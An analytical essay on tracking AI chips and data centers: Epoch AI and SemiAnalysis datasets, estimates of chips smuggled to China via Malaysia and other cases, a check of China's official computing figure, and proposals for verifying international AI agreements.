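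The dataset puts 75 per cent of the recorded capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Pilz and colleagues thought the overall distribution was broadly representative, but Federal Reserve staff are more cautious in the notes to *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. They added up the systems in Epoch AI's data and got 1,401 quintillion calculations per second for the United States in July 2025 and 359 quintillion for China. They describe the Chinese figure as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. They also left China out of their chart of planned capacity.

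Their caution seems right. In their data, American capacity grew by 52 per cent between December 2024 and July 2025, while Chinese capacity grew by 3 per cent. US export controls may explain part of the difference, but the figures would look the same if Chinese owners had announced fewer of their new systems.

Like SIPRI's cautious figures, a lower bound can still help check a declaration, because a government that declared less than that would have to explain the difference.

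### A commercial database and a visit

The broadest database belongs to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that sells access to it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that it tracks more than 5,000 data centers outside China and, since September 2026, more than 1,000 inside it. The Chinese sites have a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Other published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15, partly because many of the companies involved publish no accounts. ByteDance, the largest tenant, is private and rents nearly all of its space.

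The SemiAnalysis database also identifies the tenants of each building, which Epoch AI often cannot do. But its 24 gigawatts include ordinary data centers as well as those for AI, so the figure cannot be compared with Epoch AI's estimates of AI computing capacity. Outsiders also have to pay to see the database, as they do with IHS Jane's arms trade data. Epoch AI's data are free to download and reuse (*Frontier Data Centers*, 2025), so anyone can check them for mistakes. In a dispute between governments, an estimate that both sides can recalculate would probably be more persuasive than a more complete one that they can't.

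SemiAnalysis also visits data centers in person. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes its staff's September 2026 visit to Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The developer plans up to 800 MW of IT power and delivered the first 120 MW within a year. The cooling system has no central chillers. An unfamiliar design like this could mislead an analyst who relied only on satellite images, as happened with Fairwater, but a visitor can find out what the equipment is. However, a tour requires the owner's cooperation, whereas Epoch AI did not need Huawei's permission to buy satellite images of Horinger.

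## Tracing chips across borders from customs records, court cases and reporting

The data centers Epoch AI has located hold less than half of the world's estimated AI computing capacity. Researchers can estimate where more of the chips went by following them across borders, much as SIPRI follows weapons. Most AI chips go to private companies, so they pass through ordinary customs and enter trade statistics. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives some traders a reason to hide a shipment's destination. Researchers therefore have to estimate smuggling as well as lawful trade.

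### National shares from customs records

In October 2026 Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, which estimates each country's share of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026).

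The method relies on Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips. Most of the trade starts there, and customs records from around the world show where the goods went next. Epoch AI adds estimates of domestic production because customs records don't cover chips that China both makes and uses.

A customs record contains less detail than a SIPRI entry. It typically gives a tariff code, a partner country, a value and a quantity, but no chip model, and the codes do not separate AI servers from other computers. Estimating H100e from these records means assuming what each shipment contained.

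Computing capacity depends heavily on the type of chip. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing capacity, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. 何 attributes this to export controls and to China's reliance on weaker chips.

Epoch AI's older dataset, based mainly on announcements, gave 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. The two methods use different evidence, so their rough agreement on the American share is reassuring. They differ more on China, where both have obvious gaps.

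Goods are harder to trace when they move on after their first import. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then secretly to China, Malaysia's import records place it in Malaysia, and it may appear in China's import records only if someone declared it there. An estimate of each country's share can therefore depend on whose records the analyst trusts.

### Servers missing from Malaysia's export records

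Trade statistics allow the same check as the UN Register, since the exporting and importing countries should both record each shipment. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written by Juniewicz for Epoch AI in September 2026, compares the two countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz describes the gap as "consistent with" smuggling worth more than $3 billion.

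Smuggled goods can appear in Chinese statistics because a Chinese importer has less reason to lie to customs than the exporter does. China does not prohibit the sale of chips that the United States has restricted. Malaysian officials have caught at least one exporter declaring servers with AI chips, worth $12.2 million, as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If the shipment had got through, Malaysia's statistics would not have recorded it as servers.

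Such gaps can also have innocent explanations. In *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that import and export data never match exactly. China records imports by the country where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. As a result, China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China.

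The same difference could explain part of the Malaysian gap. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, which resells them to China. China would record an import from Malaysia, and Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. Both records would be correct, and the sales would be legal.

However, recording goods by origin could also hide smuggling through Malaysia. A server built in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in Chinese data as Taiwanese. If Juniewicz's figures follow that rule, the $3.8 billion excludes such servers unless the importer declared them as Malaysian. The gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the amount smuggled. Shipping costs and goods in transit at year-end can also cause mismatches, but probably not a sixfold one.

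Prices give a clue to what the shipments contained. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of server shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia to China by the number of units and got $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. That fits a server with eight Blackwell chips, since the chips alone would cost $264,000 to $336,000 at Epoch AI's prices.

This is good evidence that many of the units were AI servers, but it does not show that the trade was illegal. The average price jumped in 2026, after the period Juniewicz studied. In December 2025, the US government had announced that it would let companies sell some AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, so some of the expensive servers may have been sold legally.

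Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether it was lawful (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American ones. Those permits should make later gaps easier to investigate, because officials can compare them with China's records.

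### What prosecutors and journalists have alleged

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses court cases and press investigations instead of trade statistics to estimate how many chips smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. It starts with a list of alleged cases, excluding attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged source | Chips | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 H100e |
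| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 H100e |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 H100e |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 H100e |

The smaller cases range from a company called Aperia, with about 10,000 H100s, to a college student with six older A100s. But Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 per cent of the computing capacity, so the total depends heavily on two sets of allegations that no court had tested when Epoch AI published its estimate.

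Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US authorities arrested one of its co-founders and two colleagues on 19 March 2026. Prosecutors allege that they diverted servers to China through Taiwan and South East Asia, using forged documents and dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

In the indictment, prosecutors value the servers that went to a front company at $2.5 billion. They explicitly say that $510 million worth reached China, all in April and May 2025. They also say that the front company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went on to China. The 141,000 H100e in the table correspond to the full $2.5 billion, about five times the amount explicitly traced to China.

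### How the detection rate drives the total

The alleged cases could exaggerate smuggling, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They could also understate it, because nobody catches every smuggler. Epoch AI's diversion model adjusts for both. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled capacity = alleged capacity × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

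The model assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case reached China. The evidence in the Megaspeed case is weaker, so the model assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips did. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent.

A rough calculation uses the middle of each range. Three-quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100e is about 106,000, and half of Megaspeed's 111,000 is about 55,000. Adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000, and the 80 per cent accuracy rate reduces that to about 153,000. The result depends on how much smuggling investigators and journalists have detected.

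| Assumed detection rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 H100e |
| 25% | 612,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 191,000 H100e |

The same cases can therefore yield an estimate of 191,000 H100e or one eight times as high. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It differs from the rough calculation because the full model draws values at random from every range.

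The report gives two different ranges for the detection rate. The main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25 per cent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 per cent. The footnote is probably closer to what the model used. If the detection rate was modelled with a lognormal distribution, as the number of sellers was, the median would be 24.5 per cent for an interval of 10 to 60 per cent and about 28 per cent for 10 to 80 per cent. The discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the estimate.

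A larger problem is that no one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on those for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. That is sensible, but it also means that a single arrest can greatly increase the known total of alleged smuggling. The Supermicro indictment alone doubled it from 141,000 to 282,000 H100e.

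### A second estimate from sellers inside China

Epoch AI's resale model starts with sales inside China, where it is legal to sell smuggled chips and many sellers therefore advertise openly. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips.

The model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, because journalists reported fewer counts of sellers. It usually assumes that each seller handles 204 to 12,000 chips a year, but it allows higher sales for April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, moved almost $400 million of chips in that period.

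Some end users arrange their own smuggling, so the model assumes that only about 82 per cent of the chips pass through these sellers. For example, if 75 sellers each sold 2,000 chips, they would sell 150,000 in all, and the total including chips smuggled by end users would be about 183,000.

This model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide mainly because sales per seller are uncertain. Shops that claim to have chips may not have them, and several may offer the same shipment, while the largest dealers may avoid journalists.

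Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because it rests on specific cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Surprisingly, this is closer to the resale figure, because both models allow for a small chance of very high totals and averaging their draws pulls the median up.

Averaging also narrows the interval, whose low end of 290,000 is higher than that of either model. This would be justified if the two models' errors were unrelated, but the models share some evidence. Five of the smaller cases appear on both lists, and the Financial Times found that Supermicro's servers were popular with the same Chinese dealers whose sales the resale model estimates. The combined interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty somewhat.

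Even so, the range greatly affects estimates of China's computing capacity. The alleged cases equal roughly a quarter of what China made itself or bought legally, which implies that those two sources supplied about 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the interval, a third at the median and more than half at the top.

### Estimates that share their inputs

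Other researchers have reached similar totals. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave an early estimate. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended it to 2025. Epoch AI's report compares the medians.

| Period | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
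| 2024 | 136,000 chips (CNAS) | 169,000 chips |
| 2025 | 216,000 chips (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 chips |
| Both years | 452,000 H100e (ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024) | 663,000 H100e |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three estimates build on CNAS's. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's basic method, its number of sellers for 2024 and its range for sales per seller. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller sells, all three estimates would share the error. Epoch AI's diversion model, which uses the court cases, is the main new evidence.

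The estimates differ more when measured in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved newer models than CNAS did. Epoch AI counted about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 as H100s or H200s, while CNAS counted about 67 per cent. Epoch AI also counted about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 as Blackwells. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases both support the assumption that Blackwells made up a large share.

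Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Servers with H100s or B200s draw very roughly 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, which implies about 830,000 to 1.15 million chips. This is about twice Epoch AI's median of 466,000, but it includes 2026, a year for which SemiAnalysis counted at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in public trade data alone. Because the firm relies on private sources and sells the detailed data, outsiders cannot work out how much of the difference is due to the longer period.

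Some estimates also include chips that never entered China. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, concludes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. Chinese companies can generally rent chips abroad without breaking US export rules. Industry sources told the Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Those chips add to the computing power Chinese companies can use, but they would belong in Malaysia's declaration of the chips on its territory.

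### Shipments documented one at a time

The work most like SIPRI's register comes from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks using public records. C4ADS (2026) looked for individual transactions in Chinese government records, South East Asian trade data and company registers, rather than estimating a total.

C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers were companies that lacked the usual credentials and bundled the chips into much larger contracts.

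The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 450 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median for 2024 and 2025. The two findings are compatible because C4ADS counts only chips named explicitly in documents and says its results "almost certainly understate" the trade.

Records of individual shipments are far more useful than overall estimates for confronting a particular buyer or exporter. A government can dismiss an estimate of 466,000 chips as speculation more easily than a record that gives a shipment's date, product and route. But these records can't show whether smuggling is rising or falling overall, because a change in the number of cases may only reflect which documents researchers could get.

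### Megaspeed's imports and the chips that Nvidia found

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing capacity, is the subject of a different kind of check. Investigators can compare the chips that a company has imported with the chips in its data centers:

unaccounted chips = chips imported − chips lawfully sold or re-exported − chips found

The first figure is a flow, added up from several years of customs records, while the last is a stock that someone has to count on site. Either could look normal by itself, but comparing them can show that something is missing.

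Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had inspected the company's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI includes the difference of 50,000 chips in its list of alleged cases and converts it to 111,000 H100 equivalents by assuming that 80 per cent of the chips were B200s.

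A gap of 50,000 chips is serious, but it does not prove that any of them went to China. The company may have had some in a warehouse, received some after the inspections, or sold some lawfully.

The two counts may have used different units. Nvidia has sometimes counted a Blackwell chip as two GPUs. If the import figure did so and the inspection did not, a company with 50,000 Blackwells and 36,000 older chips would appear to have imported 136,000 GPUs and to hold only 86,000, even though none were missing. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but anyone repeating the comparison should rule it out. Epoch AI seems right to allow for anywhere from zero to 50,000 diverted chips.

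Nvidia's inspection was not a third check either, because Nvidia had sold hardware to Megaspeed and had a commercial interest in the answer. According to Grunewald, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling.

Nvidia's main reply is that it stopped selling to Megaspeed. US authorities say the sales ended in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed went on to import another $787 million of Nvidia hardware. That would be about 23,000 GPUs at the average value of Megaspeed's recorded imports. Both accounts could be true, because Megaspeed also bought servers from another manufacturer, Aivres, and could have kept receiving Nvidia's chips through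 it. A chip designer's list of its own customers would then miss part of the trade.

The governments involved have been slow to resolve the case. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that Megaspeed's local subsidiary was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it. Three days later the ministry said it had not cleared the company, and that visits to the data centers where the subsidiary rents space were part of regular monitoring. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. Singapore investigated several companies in 2025, including Megaspeed, and complained that it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States. The US Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation.

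At the end of November, reports emerged that a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a recent Blackwell model, had been found in a Shanghai data center linked to the same Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that made the rack, is investigating, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). Tracing the rack could show how it left the lawful supply chain, just as Conflict Armament Research traces weapons. But this would account for only 72 chips, and the rack may not have been among Megaspeed's imports.

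Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit will be much more convincing if it lists serial numbers and lets outsiders test a sample of the machines. A total alone could include chips borrowed for the count, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly got through audits with dummy servers.

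## Could independent tracking test a state's declaration of chips and data centers?

No government appears to have formally declared its AI chips to other states, but China publishes an official figure for its computing capacity that can be used for a trial check. A state with China's stock could omit about a quarter of its chips from a declaration without contradicting the best public estimates, but omitting a very large data center would be much riskier.

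### What makes weapons easy to track

SIPRI tracks ships and large aircraft best because they are distinct, visible, widely publicized and long in service. AI chips and data centers meet only some of these conditions.

| Condition | Ships and large aircraft | AI chips | Large data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Carry individual numbers | Have serial numbers, but only someone inside can read them | Have a fixed location, but can look like warehouses |
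| Visible from outside | At ports, airfields and exercises | No | Yes, if the cooling and power equipment is outdoors |
| Publicized | Makers and buyers often announce sales | Makers report revenue but seldom name buyers | Often in the United States, less often in China |
| Long in service | Decades | A few years | The building lasts, but owners replace the chips |

Chips do worst on the first two conditions because H100s are interchangeable and a rack of them can sit in an ordinary server room.

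The short life of AI chips is also a problem. You et al. think that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, more than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2026 would come from chips less than a year old. SIPRI can correct an entry for a fighter aircraft after ten years and still help show what an air force flies, but a chip count corrected after five years would mostly describe hardware that its owners had already replaced.

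One big advantage of tracking chips is that very few factories can make them. SIPRI has to follow 66 supplier states, whereas Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of factories needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. Outsiders can therefore estimate the world total fairly well, but the total doesn't show how many chips any one country has. Subtracting everyone else's chips from world production would not reveal any chips China was hiding, because a 15 per cent error in a total of 20 million H100e would be three million, which is more than China's entire estimated stock.

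### Testing China's official figure

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reports the country's "intelligent computing capacity" in EFLOPS, or billion billion calculations per second. The figure for 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). By the end of June 2026 it was 2,185 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026).

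An analyst comparing the 2025 figure with an outside count first has to know whether it refers to 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. The ministry's 1,590 EFLOPS therefore equals 1.61 million H100e if it used 16-bit arithmetic, but only 0.80 million if it used 8-bit. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that an earlier official figure, 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, was in 16-bit arithmetic, so 1.61 million is the more likely reading.

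The outside count comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which covers chips sold up to about the end of 2025.

| Chips in China | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Sum | 1,816,000 | not given |

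ChinaTalk does not give an interval for the sum, but a rough one follows from four assumptions:

1. The sum of the three medians is close to the median of the total.
2. The errors in the three estimates are unrelated, so they partly cancel out.
3. All the chips still work and are still in China.
4. The ministry counted the same kinds of chips as ChinaTalk.

low end = 1,816,000 − √(65,000² + 258,500² + 344,000²) ≈ 1.38 million

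high end = 1,816,000 + √(110,000² + 893,000² + 196,000²) ≈ 2.74 million

The numbers under each root are the distances from the medians to the ends of their intervals. The official figure of 1.61 million falls inside the range, so it is consistent with the outside count. If the ministry had used 8-bit arithmetic, its figure would be 0.80 million, well below the 1.15 million total from the low ends of ChinaTalk's three intervals. The same official number can therefore pass or fail the check depending on its unit, which a news report may not mention.

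The range also shows how much a state could hide. If a state really had 1.82 million H100e, as ChinaTalk's medians imply, it could declare 1.38 million, the bottom of the range, and leave out about 435,000 (24 per cent). If the errors in the three estimates all went the same way, it could leave out about 670,000 (37 per cent). In the worst case, a state with 2.74 million H100e, the top of the range, could declare 1.38 million and hide half its stock.

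A state might also declare more capacity than it has. If an agreement required each side to cut its capacity by a third, for example, chips that a state had declared but did not have would be the easiest to give up. A state with 1.82 million H100e could overstate its total by about 50 per cent without exceeding the range.

Independent estimates can also test changes over time. The official figure doubled in the second half of 2025, from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS, an increase of about 810,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 530,000 H100e in all of 2025, and ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in another 312,000. Together these barely exceed the official increase for just six months. Smaller Chinese chip designers could have supplied some of the rest, but ChinaTalk estimates their sales at only about 200,000 H100e over all years. Owners may have installed older chips late, the ministry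 may have started counting more facilities, or both outside estimates may be too low. An inspector would want to ask the ministry about this jump, even though the year-end total looks plausible.

Comparing official totals with the Top500 list of supercomputers is much less useful. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that an official total of 1,882 EFLOPS was more than 6,000 times the Chinese capacity on the list. The Top500 ranks systems by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic and includes only those whose owners submit results, so a huge gap is not evidence of a secret stockpile.

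ChinaTalk made a second estimate from how much computing power China's AI models need for training and use. The two analysts worked separately, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Their agreement gives some support to the total, but it doesn't test the figure for chips inside China, because the total includes about one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad and that other states would have to declare. ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

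### How much fits in a site that nobody has listed

Epoch AI's database of data centers misses many sites under 100 MW, so the next step is to work out how many such sites a state would need to house the 435,000 H100e, assuming each has just under 100 MW of IT power and uses all of it for AI.

| Type of chip | Basis for the estimate | H100e in 100 MW | Sites needed for 435,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
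| Nvidia B200 | 1,000 watts per chip, 1.74 times that with overheads, 2.5 H100e each | 144,000 | about 3 |
| Nvidia H100 | 6 MW for 5,000 chips | 83,000 | about 5 |
| Huawei 910B and 910C | Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger | 48,000 | about 9 |
| Huawei 950DT | Epoch AI's forecast for Horinger | 27,000 | about 16 |

Three sites is a worryingly small number, but a 90 MW data center can be seen, and a government with more analysts than Epoch AI could look for it.

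Much smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Hiding 435,000 H100e would take 87 clusters of that size, drawing about 520 MW in total. SemiAnalysis counts over 24 GW of data center capacity in China, so the hidden clusters would use about 2 per cent of it. Each could occupy a floor or two of a building that analysts already know about and have no reason to suspect.

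Whether such clusters matter depends on what the states have agreed. One cluster of 5,000 chips would make little difference under a cap on each country's total, but it could make a great deal under a limit on training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By their figures, 100,000 H100e would reach that limit in under three hours and 1,000 H100e in about 12 days. A hidden 6 MW cluster would need just over two days.

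A declaration that lists every large site is much easier to test than one that gives only a national total. An analyst who finds an unlisted 300 MW AI data center has caught an omission, even if the national total is uncertain.

The state could still list a site but understate its size. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time, so a declaration could be almost 30 per cent too low without looking wrong. Checking many sites helps. If a state declared ten sites of equal size and the errors in the estimates were unrelated, the estimate of their combined power would be within about 11 per cent of the true value 80 per cent of the time. But if Epoch AI had misunderstood a cooling design that all ten sites used, combining the estimates would not reduce the error from that mistake.

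### Whether to follow the chips or look for the buildings

Researchers who study how states could verify an AI agreement disagree about what to track. Scher and Thiergart, in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research organization, argue for tracking chips from the factory onwards. Governments would first locate existing chips through self-reports and inspections. They would then use security cameras, or devices on the chips that confirm their location, to make sure none left unnoticed.

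Their main reason is that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 clusters of 5,000, each small enough to hide. A government could afford this even if splitting the work made it 30 per cent more expensive. Scher and Thiergart also argue that a search for data centers would turn up too many buildings. When they wrote, more than 80 per cent of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI, and some data centers housed classified government networks that no state would want to open.

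This plan starts late, since manufacturers delivered about 20 million H100e before any such system existed. The problem would shrink if sales kept growing at the same rate, because those chips would be less than 20 per cent of the world's stock by the end of 2027.

However, old chips also become more useful as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. A hidden stock of old chips could therefore train better models every year, even as it shrank as a share of the world total.

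Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

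They treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. Their scheme also checks what the chips are doing, not just how many there are. Even an accurate declaration of 100,000 chips would not show whether the owner was using them to run a chatbot or train a banned model.

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, satellite images and similar evidence would determine where inspectors go. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, so it needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible too. Aluminium smelters use similar amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit all of them to make sure none had become a secret data center.

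Scher and colleagues also rate how useful each method would be for international verification.

| Size of cluster | Satellite and aerial images | Monitoring of electricity | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 H100e | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 H100e | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 to 100 H100e | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

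These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results, and the last column looks optimistic. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A cluster of 100 chips might need only a few staff.

A more basic problem is that most layered schemes need the consent of the state under suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and they note that nuclear inspectors already presume the worst in such cases. But this only helps once states have signed an agreement. Until then, most of the public's evidence comes from satellite images and open sources, which Baker and colleagues regard as supplements. They also expect that states could get around the checks on and near the chips until researchers make substantial progress.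 Whistleblower programmes and interviews, however, need little new technology.

The Federation of American Scientists is more positive about satellite images and recommends them as one way to verify a future agreement. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyses images of nuclear sites. Images taken during construction can be especially helpful because, before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

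Most of the sites analysts have studied this way were already in the news, though, and a secret one would not be. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that it may not be feasible to find a large data center in images without knowing roughly where to look. Analysts can narrow the search for the very largest sites by looking for transmission lines. A state could avoid detection by building only small sites, but it would have to pay for more network links and more staff, and any of the extra employees might reveal the secret. These drawbacks are real, but they probably wouldn't stop a determined government.

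Inspectors with legal powers should track chips, because they can demand sales records and read serial numbers. Epoch AI and other outside researchers can do neither, so they have a better chance of finding something missing from a state's declaration by looking for data centers.

### Errors that spread from one dataset to another

Estimates from chip sales, data centers and smuggling cases partly depend on the same numbers, which makes them a weaker check than independent estimates would be. For example, the estimated coverage of Epoch AI's data center database depends on Epoch's chip sales data. If the true world total were 20 per cent higher than those data imply, the database would cover about 38 per cent of the world's capacity instead of 46 per cent, and nothing in the data center research would reveal the mistake.

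Independent estimates can also be too high. You et al. based their total for Amazon's Trainium2 chips on two data centers, and every 100,000 chips overcounted there added 200,000 to the total. Their total was 1.1 million chips too high, or about 730,000 H100e. That was less than 4 per cent of the world's stock, but it equals 40 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for chips in China. An error of this size could therefore ruin a test of one country's declaration, even though it hardly matters for global trends.

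Epoch AI's data on chip components are only a partial check on estimates of chip sales. They could show that an estimate is too high if the chips would have required more memory or packaging than the industry produced, but an estimate within that limit could still be wrong.

ChinaTalk's count is not independent of Epoch AI's either, because it uses Epoch AI's data for Nvidia's legal sales and for Huawei. If Epoch AI has overestimated Huawei's production, ChinaTalk has too. A government could therefore dispute both counts by discrediting Epoch AI's data.

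An error that affects every owner's estimate matters less when comparing two owners. Epoch AI explains that if Nvidia had sold more chips than Epoch estimates, the totals for all of Nvidia's customers would rise together. The ratio between two countries that both buy from Nvidia may therefore be more reliable than either country's total. This helps little in comparing the United States and China, because Chinese companies designed half of China's estimated stock and smugglers supplied another quarter.

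### How governments and companies could hide capacity

These estimates were all made when few owners had a strong reason to hide their data centers. An agreement limiting computing capacity would give owners a strong reason to hide them.

The simplest step would be to stop publishing information. For example, a national government could classify data center permits. Classifying permits would hurt forecasts most, because analysts could still measure the cooling equipment once it was installed, as they did at Horinger. Companies could also disclose less in their accounts. If Nvidia stopped reporting its data center revenue separately, the main method for counting its chips would become much less accurate.

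A state could also copy Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI says its cooling model can't measure this design. Disclosing that limit is good scientific practice, but it also helps anyone trying to avoid detection. More powerful chips should make the design harder to use, though a state that cared more about secrecy than cost could spread its chips out.

Governments could also restrict satellite images. A 1996 US law already stops American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from foreign suppliers. Epoch AI buys images from the American company Vantor and the European company Airbus, so no single government could cut off its supply. If several governments did, researchers would still have free images from Sentinel-2, which would show a large building but not the cooling equipment that analysts need to see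 to estimate its power.

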